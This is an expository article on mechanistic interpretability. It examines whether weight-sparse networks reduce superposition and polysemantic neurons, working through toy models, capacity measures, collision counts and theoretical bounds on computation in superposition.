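# Does weight sparsity reduce superposition and polysemantic neurons?

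## Superposition, polysemantic neurons and weight sparsity

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. The network computes them by multiplying the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adding a constant (the bias) to each result and applying a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any neuron is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards by explaining a network's behaviour through its internal parts.

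That would be easier if each neuron responded to a single feature, meaning one property of the input such as "inside a quoted string". Some neurons, called monosemantic, do this, but many more are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features. Lawrence Chan, in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024), mentions neurons in image models that fire on both poetry and dice. He also cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The short explanations it produced captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them.

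A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. One proposed remedy is weight sparsity, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) under this constraint. They reasoned that a neuron with few connections has little opportunity to spread a concept over many places. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint gives features their own units or leaves them sharing units, partly because they use one word for several things.

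### Features as directions

The usual starting point treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Suppose that the layer has m dimensions and that the network keeps track of d features with values f₁, f₂ and so on, where zero means that the feature is absent. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m numbers. The activation vector h is then the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

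h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The matrix W has the directions as its columns. A simple way to read feature i back is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the wanted value multiplied by a scale factor. The other terms are interference, the error that other features contribute because their directions overlap with wᵢ. The matrix WᵀW contains these dot products, with the squared lengths on its diagonal and the overlaps off it. If every off-diagonal entry is zero, the directions are orthogonal and each feature can be read without interference.

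However, a space of m dimensions has room for only m orthogonal directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum overlap when there are more. For d directions of length one, the squared off-diagonal entries of their matrix of dot products add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For five features in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves. A wide layer can hold many more features with little overlap between any two, because the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition uses these directions, and although they overlap, a suitable decoder can still recover each feature to a good approximation.

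In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do this. Each input x was a list of synthetic features, which were zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random numbers between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilt it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of biases. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

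In their example with five features and two dimensions, when the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

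The ReLU reduces interference between features. If only feature i is active, the output for another feature j receives (wⱼ · wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ. When the two directions point away from each other, this number is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps in the same way, but it also shrinks the values that the network should pass through. The remaining error comes mostly from inputs where several features are active together, which are uncommon when features are rare.

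Later mathematical work supports parts of this account. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error in models of this kind, and the bounds are tight when features are very rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the relevant regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. It is less certain how much of the account applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Treating each feature as a single direction is also a simplification, since Shi and colleagues list concepts in trained language models that occupy several dimensions or lie along curves.

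### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one neuron, and can be worked out completely by hand. The features f₁ and f₂ each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The neuron stores them with weights +1 and −1, so W = [1, −1] and h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | ReLU(h), ReLU(−h) |
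|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

Recovery fails only in the last row, where the two features cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of it. That fraction is about 95% if each feature appears in one input out of twenty, and 99% if each appears in one out of a hundred.

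A linear decoder does far worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ from h explains a share of f₁'s variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and h has variance 2p(1 − p), twice that of f₁, so the share is one half for every p, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that when a linear probe (a linear decoder fitted to a network's activations) recovers a feature badly, the feature may still be present in a form that a nonlinear decoder can read.

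It is useful to have a number for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1, and overlaps pull the number down towards 0. For the pair above, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has a capacity of one half. The five features of the pentagon have two fifths each. In both cases the capacities add up to the width of the layer, and this is the most they can ever add up to: the sum never exceeds m. Scherlis and colleagues use the limit as a budget and ask how a network should best divide it among its features.

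Capacity measures only geometry. If the weights in the example change from [1, −1] to [1, 1], each feature still has a capacity of one half, because squaring removes the sign. But now h = f₁ + f₂, and no decoder can distinguish an input with only the first feature from an input with only the second. The directions overlap, but this isn't superposition in the useful sense, because the features can no longer be recovered from h.

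### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In the one-neuron example, the neuron is polysemantic because the features are in superposition. But polysemanticity and superposition don't always occur together.

Suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, so the first neuron now carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron responds to both features and looks polysemantic when inspected on its own. But the dot product of the two directions is still zero, WᵀW is unchanged, each feature still has a capacity of 1, and rotating back recovers both values exactly. Rotating the coordinates of the activations can therefore change whether neurons are polysemantic without changing how much the feature directions overlap.

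Which coordinates are worth studying depends on the layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and gives features some tendency to align with them. The residual stream of a transformer, the vector that its layers read from and write to, ordinarily has no special axes. If you rotated it and adjusted the surrounding weights to compensate, the network would behave identically.

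Chan treats superposition as one hypothesis about why neurons are observed to be polysemantic, and gives further explanations that don't involve it. Training may stop at a good but untidy solution, and features can land on the same neuron by accident while other neurons are unused. The task may also favor neurons that mix features. For example, a small network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² and subtracting, so its neurons respond to both inputs although there are only two quantities to represent. Chan had not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

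Superposition implies polysemantic neurons more reliably than the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" causes as much confusion as "polysemantic", because it can describe the data, the activations or the weights.

Feature sparsity is a property of the data, meaning that each feature is present in few inputs. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most words in a body of text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. The probability p above measures feature sparsity, and a small p favors superposition because features then rarely interfere with each other. Activation sparsity and weight sparsity, by contrast, are properties of the network that researchers impose in the hope of discouraging features from sharing units.

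Activation sparsity means few neurons are active on any one input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer fire at a time. They then had another language model describe what each neuron responds to. Using only that description, the model had to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer that modelled the text equally well and 50% for guessing. This design doesn't limit how many connections a neuron has, and Korznikov and colleagues treat weight sparsity as a different kind of constraint.

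In a weight-sparse model, most weights are fixed at zero for every input. Weight sparsity is usually measured by the weight L0, the number of nonzero weights. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A mixture-of-experts model is not weight-sparse, because nearly all of its weights are nonzero even though it uses only some of them for each input.

There are two main ways to make weights sparse. The older one, pruning, trains an ordinary dense network and then removes the weights that seem to matter least. The other enforces sparsity during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that aim for interpretability by design. Gao and colleagues let the training algorithm update all the weights at each step, then keep the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They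 start with a dense network and gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, in most runs over the first half of training.

Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are harder to separate in experiments than in theory. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, allowing only about one in four to be nonzero in most parts of the network, and found that some activation sparsity helped on top of the weight sparsity. They also found that residual stream activations became sparser as the weights did. So when a weight-sparse transformer has cleaner neurons than a dense one, the missing connections may not be the only cause.

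In the small examples, the code with one feature per neuron uses two nonzero weights, the rotated version of that code uses four, and the pair that shares a single neuron uses two. A limit of two weights therefore excludes the rotated code but permits the other two, so the limit alone does not favour separate neurons over a shared one.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

One can test whether a neuron responds to one thing by collecting the inputs that activate it, preferably from the whole range of data the network handles, and checking whether they have something in common. The answer depends on what counts as one thing. Elhage and colleagues treat cat and car as two features and cat-plus-car as a mixture, but offer no definition of a feature that they are confident in.

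*Do feature directions overlap?* The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure this overlap. Inspecting individual neurons can't answer this question, as the rotated pair shows. Researchers can read the overlap directly from the matrix in a toy model, but in a trained language model they don't know the directions beforehand and have to estimate them, so the answer is only as good as the estimate.

Different computations can share the same weight. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that has to double each of two features, which it stores as an opposite pair in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles the value in that dimension, and with it both features. Both computations use this weight, so there is no good way to assign it to only one of them.

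Even units that each represent a single concept can be connected by weights that serve no useful purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the neurons of a one-layer transformer with components that are closer to monosemantic, then calculated the effective weight between every pair of parts. The largest weight leading directly from the text fragment "IN" to the model's output favours "utions" as the next fragment, although that continuation never occurs in the training data and the weight only makes predictions worse. Turner and colleagues attribute this weight to the narrow residual stream, which all these connections must pass through, and argue that such weights would remain even with a perfect set of features.

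A weight may also look simple only because it has been studied on a single task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), therefore measured the effect of removing one weight at a time across a broad body of text. In their weight-sparse transformers, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an effect that a short explanation could describe, far more than in dense models. This result is about individual weights and doesn't show whether feature directions overlap.

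## The view that few connections separate features

A transformer's neurons read from and write to the coordinates of its residual stream, called residual channels. In a dense model, every neuron connects to every channel. Gao and colleagues reason that limiting each neuron to a few channels makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels or use more neurons than necessary to represent it.

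Suppose ten neurons in later layers use the feature "inside a quoted string". If a single channel carries it, each neuron needs one weight to read it, or ten in total. If the feature is spread equally across 50 channels, each neuron needs 50 weights to read all of it, or 500 in total. A dense model has those weights anyway, so spreading the feature doesn't add any. Under a fixed weight L0, the extra 490 have to come from other computations. Surplus neurons also use up weights, because each needs its own connections.

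This explains why a feature might use few neurons, but not why two features would use different ones, because in the earlier two-feature example sharing one neuron took as many weights as using two. The best reply is that superposition saves neurons, while a limit on weights makes connections the scarce resource. Sharing the neuron then saves nothing scarce, and it still causes an error whenever both features are present. Shi and colleagues make a related general point, that any claim about efficiency has to specify which resource a representation saves. Sharing does save connections in some networks, though. In the network that doubles two features with a single weight, using separate neurons would require a second weight.

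### More neurons for the same number of weights

A layer can spare extra neurons only if it has plenty of them. Gao and colleagues therefore make their models wider while holding the weight L0 constant. They point out that the wider model is strictly more expressive because it can reproduce any narrower one by leaving the additional neurons unused. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, because the same number of weights is spread over more neurons.

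A layer of eight neurons with 32 inputs has 256 weights, and if all of them are nonzero, there is only one possible wiring. Sixteen neurons with the same 32 inputs have 512 possible connections. If 256 of those are nonzero, each neuron has 16 inputs on average, and there are about 2⁵⁰⁷ ways to choose which connections exist. Training can use this freedom to give different neurons different inputs. In general, according to Gao and colleagues, it takes roughly L0 × log N bits to specify which of a model's N parameters are nonzero, where L0 is the number of nonzero parameters.

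This view is based on the superposition hypothesis. As Gao and colleagues state it, a dense model approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. If that is right, one could train the larger network directly. When they announced the work, they described their plan as training untangled networks with many more neurons, and called the wider project "a very ambitious bet".

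### Counting collisions

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) quantified the idea that neurons with fewer inputs mix fewer features. They used a task in which the features are known. The network receives m true-or-false variables and must output whether a logical formula is true. The formula has C clauses and is true if at least one clause is true. A clause is true if all k of its variables (its literals) are true, and no variable appears in more than one clause. Each clause counts as one feature.

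A single neuron can detect a clause of four literals if it has a weight of 1 from each literal and a bias of −3. After the ReLU, it outputs 1 when all four are true and 0 otherwise. The neuron needs a connection to every literal in the clause, and Kong and colleagues say that a neuron with these connections *covers* the clause. A collision occurs when one neuron covers two clauses. They expect collisions to make learning harder because the two clauses push the neuron's weights in conflicting directions during training.

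In a dense layer of r neurons, every neuron covers every clause, so any given pair of clauses collides r times. Kong and colleagues then apply what they call Fixed Parameter Expansion. They split each neuron into α sub-neurons, each of which keeps a fraction 1/α of the inputs, so the number of input weights stays the same. (The sub-neurons also need extra output weights, and to make up for these they prune the smallest weights in the network.)

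For the calculation, suppose that each sub-neuron draws its d = m/α inputs at random. The probability that it gets all k literals of a given clause is

p = [d(d − 1) … (d − k + 1)] / [m(m − 1) … (m − k + 1)] ≈ (d/m)ᵏ = α⁻ᵏ

Two clauses have 2k literals between them, so the probability of getting both is about α⁻²ᵏ. There are αr sub-neurons, and multiplying gives the expected numbers:

- sub-neurons that cover a given clause: αr × α⁻ᵏ = r α^−(k−1)
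- sub-neurons that cover a given pair of clauses: αr × α⁻²ᵏ = r α^−(2k−1)

Kong and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of eight neurons and eight clauses of four literals each, or 32 inputs in total. The formulas give the following numbers for that network.

| α | Sub-neurons | Inputs per sub-neuron | Covering a given clause | Covering a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
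| 2 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/2048 |

Splitting each neuron in two cuts the expected collisions for a pair of clauses from 8 to 1/16, a factor of 128. The approximation is meant for layers with many inputs and is somewhat too high for only 32. The exact values for α = 2 are 0.81 sub-neurons per clause and 0.02 per pair, so collisions are even rarer than in the table.

The argument also works without probability. A neuron with fewer than 2k inputs cannot cover two clauses of k literals each, however training sets its weights. For clauses of four literals, a limit of seven inputs per neuron therefore rules out collisions. Ideally, each of the eight neurons has only the four inputs of its own clause, and the layer needs 32 input weights instead of the dense layer's 256.

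### What a random split loses

Coverage also falls, but more slowly. With α = 2, it drops by a factor of 8 while collisions drop by a factor of 128. Part of the fall in collisions is therefore not an improvement, because sub-neurons rarely cover two clauses partly as a result of rarely covering even one. A better measure is the chance that a sub-neuron covering one clause also covers a particular other clause, which falls from 1 in the dense layer to about α⁻ᵏ, or 1/16, after the split.

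Kong and colleagues state that the split preserves coverage "with high probability", and their appendix gives the condition for this. All αr sub-neurons miss a given clause with probability (1 − p)^(αr), which is approximately e^(−r/α^(k−1)). The probability that they miss at least one of the C clauses is at most C times as large. To keep it below a tolerance ε, the layer needs

r > α^(k−1) ln(C/ε)

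For eight clauses, α = 2 and a tolerance of 5%, this comes to 8 × ln 160, or about 41 neurons before the split. With α = 4 it is about 325. The illustrative network has eight neurons, so the bound on its probability of missing a clause is 8/e, or about 2.9, which is above 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. Calculated with the exact p, the chance that no sub-neuron covers a given clause is 44%, so on average a random split leaves three or four of the eight clauses without a neuron that could detect them alone.

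As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation also assumes that every sub-neuron draws its inputs independently, whereas Fixed Parameter Expansion divides each neuron's inputs into parts that don't overlap. In a small network, dividing the inputs this way only lowers the chance of missing a clause from 44% to 43%, and it doesn't change the expected number of collisions. The collision count therefore cannot explain why they found that non-overlapping parts generally gave better accuracy than overlapping ones. One plausible reason is that independent draws waste connections, since with α = 2 each input of the original neuron has a one-in-four chance of reaching neither sub-neuron.

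The network may still be able to detect a clause that no single sub-neuron covers. One sub-neuron can check the first two literals, another can check the last two, and the output layer can add the results. But this brings interference back. Suppose the network handles two clauses this way, and each of the four sub-neurons outputs 1 when both of its literals are true. A complete clause produces a total of 2, but so does half of one clause together with half of the other. For small r, then, a random split reduces the sharing of neurons between features but spreads some features across several neurons, which few connections were supposed to discourage.

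A sub-neuron without a collision may still respond to more than one clause. With 16 of the 32 inputs, it receives at least one literal from an average of 7.6 of the eight clauses. The collision count excludes these partial overlaps, although they can make a neuron polysemantic. The count is best read as a measure of how often one neuron could compute two whole features.

Splitting neurons by clause avoids the loss of coverage. If all four literals of a clause always go to the same sub-neuron, one part of each original neuron still covers that clause, and coverage stays at 8. If the clauses are grouped at random, four to each half, two given clauses share a sub-neuron with probability 3/7, or about 3.4 times on average across the eight neurons. A random split of the literals averages only 1/16. Splits by clause were still generally more accurate in Kong and colleagues' tests on such formulas,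 so a low collision count helps little unless the features also stay whole.

This affects how far the calculation applies to weight-sparse transformers. Kong and colleagues choose the connections once and then mostly keep them, while Gao and colleagues let training reselect the surviving weights at every step. Training could in principle find the inputs that belong together, and then the poor coverage calculated for random wiring would not apply. But the collision argument does not show that training finds them.

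### What the view takes for granted

Having few connections can separate features only if a shortage of neurons is a main reason they mix. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a shortage can at least cause mixing. They took a layer of 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which fire at a time, from their language model and trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. They then measured which neurons in the two layers tend to be active together. For each neuron in the narrow layer, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of this shared activity. One neuron in the narrow layer combined a neuron that predicts body parts after "own" with another that predicts time expressions after "upon".

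Extra neurons seem to separate features only when combined with some constraint. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense model with the full 8,192 neurons per layer and no limit on how many could fire. Descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity correctly 67% of the time. That is close to the 61% for the narrower dense model, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, and far from the 87% for the model with the activation limit. This experiment constrained activations, so it only indirectly supports constraining weights.

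A shortage of neurons is also only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Kong and colleagues' results are consistent with a shortage, since splitting helped less when the dense network already had enough neurons. But that benefit was in accuracy, and a neuron can mix features without making the network less accurate.

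The view also requires a model wide enough for all the features, and it is unclear how wide that is. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in their sparse models are still often spread over several units that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that more width might resolve this. Their models have hidden dimensions in the thousands, while sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, can have millions. Gao and colleagues also allow that a small amount of superposition may simply be advantageous. The usable width of their models is also smaller than the nominal width, because the training procedure leaves many neurons dead, meaning that they never become active.

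Finally, the features must have few inputs. Four literals out of 32 is a favourable case, and the coverage condition gets exponentially harder to meet as k grows. With eight literals per clause and everything else unchanged, the number of neurons required rises from 41 to about 650. A network can sometimes avoid this by building a broad feature in stages, with each neuron combining a few simpler features, but that takes more neurons and sometimes more layers. Some knowledge is harder to break up this way. To predict code, for example, a model benefits from knowing how often each token follows each other token, which is a separate fact for every pair. Gao and colleagues gave the model a dense table for these frequencies, with one entry for each pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 2,048, so the sparse weights did not have to store them.

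## The view that sparse networks still share units

Limiting connections restricts how many features can share a neuron, but superposition needs only two. Suppose a layer of n units stores 2n features in pairs, and each unit reads one feature of its pair with weight +1 and the other with weight −1, like the single neuron in the earlier example. The weight matrix has n rows and 2n columns, so 2n of its 2n² entries are nonzero, a fraction of 1/n. With 1,000 units, the layer stores 2,000 features with one weight in a thousand nonzero, about the same fraction as in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

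Features from different pairs don't overlap, so the results for a single pair apply to each pair. Each feature has a capacity of one half, and a ReLU decoder recovers rare features almost perfectly.

The units in this example have to pass on negative numbers. Residual channels can do that, but a ReLU neuron would turn −1 into 0 and lose the second feature. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a bias of +1 fixes this. The neuron then outputs 1 when both features are absent, 2 when only the first is present and 0 when only the second is. But it is active on nearly every input, so a limit on active neurons, like the one Gao and colleagues add, would discourage this arrangement. Weights of 1 and 2 with no bias avoid both problems. The neuron then outputs 0 when both features are absent and a different number (1, 2 or 3) for each other combination, so later neurons can recover both features exactly.

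Some pairs of features can share a unit without any loss of accuracy. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give the example of "heads" and "tails" stored as opposite directions on one axis. Recovery fails only when both features occur together, which never happens, so separate units would not make the network more accurate. Whether such a unit is polysemantic depends on whether one counts heads and tails as two features or one.

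Only a limit of one input per neuron would exclude every arrangement of this kind, and neurons with one input can't combine features. Suppose a layer of such neurons has to compute the AND of x₁ and x₂, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each neuron depends on a single input, so any weighted sum of their outputs has the form g(x₁) + h(x₂). For an AND, g(0) + h(0), g(1) + h(0) and g(0) + h(1) must all be 0. But then g(1) + h(1) is also 0, when it should be 1. A layer therefore needs neurons with at least two inputs to compute functions like AND, and two inputs are enough for sharing.

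### Many ANDs from few neurons

The paired layer only stores features. Networks also compute new features from old ones, and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that neurons can share this work too. Its main task has m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them 1 ("on") at a time. The network must make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.

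The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons, and wire them at random:

1. Each neuron reads each input with weight 1 with probability q, and otherwise with weight 0. Its bias is −1. It therefore stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on, and then outputs the number that are on, minus one.
2. To read the AND of a particular pair, the readout takes all the neurons that happen to read both inputs, about q²n of the n neurons, and averages their outputs.
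3. If both inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If they are not both on, a neuron in the group can respond only when it also reads other inputs that are on, which is unlikely when few inputs are on and q is small.

The errors come from the last step. Suppose exactly three inputs are on and q is 0.1. The expected average is 1.1 if both members of the pair are on, 0.2 if one is, and about 0.03 if neither is. A cutoff of 0.5 separates the first case from the other two. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, about 100 neurons read any given pair, and the layer has roughly 50 ANDs for every neuron.

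These are only averages. With half a million pairs and many possible inputs, some readings would be wrong by chance, whereas the theorem guarantees a small error for all of them at once. Hänni and colleagues set q = log²m/√n, so about log⁴m neurons read each pair. For a fixed s, they bound the error by a multiple of log⁴m/√n. The error stays below a chosen ε if the width n is on the order of log⁸m/ε². This width eventually grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, which grows as m².

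The saving may appear only when the number of inputs is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, which gives 2.5 trillion neurons if the unknown constant is 1. That is five times the number of pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take fewer neurons. The theorem therefore does not give a realistic width for a network of this size, although the averages above suggest that less strict versions of the idea can work in much smaller layers.

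The random wiring uses a small fraction of the possible connections, but each neuron still has many inputs. Substituting the width into the formula for q gives about ε/log²m. For a million inputs and an error of 0.1, that is one in 4,000 possible connections, which is sparser than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. At that sparsity each neuron receives about 250 inputs, and this number grows almost in proportion to m. The theorem by itself therefore does not establish whether neurons with only a handful of connections can compute in superposition.

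### A layer with four connections per neuron

Sparse networks can still share units, at least in an example small enough to check by hand. The network has eight inputs, labeled 000 to 111 in binary. A separate neuron reads each group of four inputs whose labels together have an even number of 1s in every digit position, such as 000, 001, 010 and 011. There are 14 such groups. Each pair of inputs belongs to exactly three of them, and each set of three inputs belongs to exactly one. Every neuron has weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and the readout for a pair averages the outputs of the three neurons that read both inputs.

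Suppose that at most two inputs are on. If the two inputs in the pair are on, all three neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only one of them is on, along with an input outside the pair, exactly one of the three neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1/3. If neither is on, the average is 1/3 or 0. A cutoff of one half therefore always gives the correct AND, and 14 neurons compute all 28 ANDs.

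Half of the possible weights in this layer are nonzero, but placing many copies side by side, each with its own eight inputs, makes the combined layer much sparser. With 125 copies, there are 1,000 inputs, 1,750 neurons and 3,500 ANDs, and only 0.4% of the input weights are nonzero. The readings are still correct if at most two of the 1,000 inputs are on. Each neuron has four connections and the layer computes two new features per neuron, so even a strict limit on connections permits some computation in superposition.

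The downsides of sharing are also easy to count in the small layer. The table compares this layer with one neuron per pair and with the random wiring for 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons.

| Layout | Neurons per AND | Input weights per AND | Readout weights per AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four inputs per neuron | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random wiring, q = 0.1 | 1/50 | about 2 | about 100 |

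The two shared layouts use fewer neurons but no fewer weights. All three layouts need about the same number of input weights, and the shared ones need more readout weights because several neurons must be averaged to cancel the interference. A later neuron that sums many ANDs can merge its readout weights into at most one per neuron, but the errors then add up too. In the eight-input layer with two inputs on, the averages for all 28 pairs sum to 6, although only one AND is true. So under a fixed weight L0, with neurons to spare, one neuron per pair looks like the better choice for this task. This supports the argument that limiting weights favours separate units, although the same construction shows that the limit doesn't force units to be separate.

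### Compressed inputs need dense weights

In all of these layouts, every input has its own unit. In a transformer, a neuron may instead read from a residual stream in which the inputs are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which needs a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof multiplies the sparse random wiring by a matrix that first recovers each input from its direction. If those directions are spread over many residual channels, as nearly orthogonal directions usually are, the product is no longer sparse. A neuron that uses 250 inputs then has to read most of the stream.

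*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) describes a network whose inputs and outputs are both compressed. The network computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs exactly, as long as at most two inputs are on. It needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log²m′ parameters. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, the method assigns each output a random set of about log m′ neurons and sends both of the output's inputs to that set. A bias of −1 leaves the set active only when both inputs are on, apart from interference that later steps remove. Inputs that take part in many ANDs need other methods, because their connections would overlap too much.

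The matrices that do this routing are sparse, but the intermediate vector between them is wide, with an entry for each input feature. To keep the network narrow, Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices together in advance. By their description, each entry of the product is proportional to the number of successes in r independent trials, each with probability 1/r. For large r, that number is zero with a probability of about 37%, so about 63% of the weights in the finished network are nonzero. Keeping the matrices separate and sparse would require a neuron for every entry of the wide vector, and that layer would no longer be in superposition.

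These two results are therefore weak evidence about weight-sparse models. They show that a narrow network can compute on compressed features, but their matrices would violate a strict weight limit.

### How many features a given number of connections allows

Adler and Shavit also prove a lower limit on the size of such a network. They consider a single architecture whose parameters decide which of many functions it computes. The network could output a list of m′ ANDs in m′! orders, each of which is a different function. Someone who knows the architecture can run it with the given parameters to find out which order they encode, so the parameters identify one of m′! possibilities. For almost all orders, that takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log m′. For 1,000 outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 8,530 bits.

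The bound keeps the same order of magnitude if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below one half, of the test inputs. To convert it into a neuron count, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers with n × n matrices and a constant number of bits per weight. Such a network holds on the order of n² bits, so it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. In the extreme case of a single matrix of one-bit weights, 1,000 outputs would need at least 93 neurons.

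A network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, far fewer than it can store, since that number grows exponentially with n. In related work, Apollo Research concluded that the number of small networks that can be packed into a large one depends on their total parameter count, not on how many neurons they have.

Since the bound counts bits, a short calculation extends it to sparse weights, a case that Adler and Shavit do not work out. Suppose that each of the n neurons in a layer has c nonzero incoming weights. There are cn such weights. Describing one of them takes about log n bits for its position, plus a constant number b for its value. For a fixed number of layers, the description must be long enough to satisfy

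cn(log n + b) ≥ k m′ log m′

where k is a constant. If the layer computes more features than it has neurons, log m′ is larger than log n. The logarithms then cancel up to a constant, which leaves

m′/n ≤ K c

for another constant K. The number of features computed per neuron is at most proportional to the number of connections per neuron. If the positions are fixed in advance and training only chooses the values, the positions carry no information, and the cap falls to about c/log m′. Setting c = n in that version gives back the n²/log n of a dense network.

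Ignoring the constants, a layer of 1,000 neurons with ten connections each could compute about 10,000 features, while a dense layer of the same width could compute about 100,000. The eight-input example fits this pattern, with four connections and two features per neuron. Storage has a simpler limit when every feature starts out with its own input unit. Each feature needs at least one connection to reach the layer, so n neurons with c connections each can store at most cn features. The paired layer reaches this limit. Having few connections therefore limits sharing, and keeps the number of stored features far below the exponential number possible in a dense layer, but it still allows more than one feature per neuron.

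The cap on computation holds in the worst case over a family of functions, so a particular function can exceed it. For example, a network that computes the AND of every pair needs no bits to specify which pairs it computes, and for very large m the random wiring gives far more ANDs per neuron than each neuron has connections. If a later layer has to pick out particular ANDs, its readout weights must encode which ones. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. In that case, with errors allowed, Adler and Shavit can show only that the description needs on the order of m′ bits, which raises the cap calculated above by a factor of about log n.

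A trained language model computes one function, and nobody has shown that it behaves like a typical member of such a family. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument by defining the family as the functions an architecture would learn from different orderings of its training text. They leave open whether these orderings would produce sufficiently different functions.

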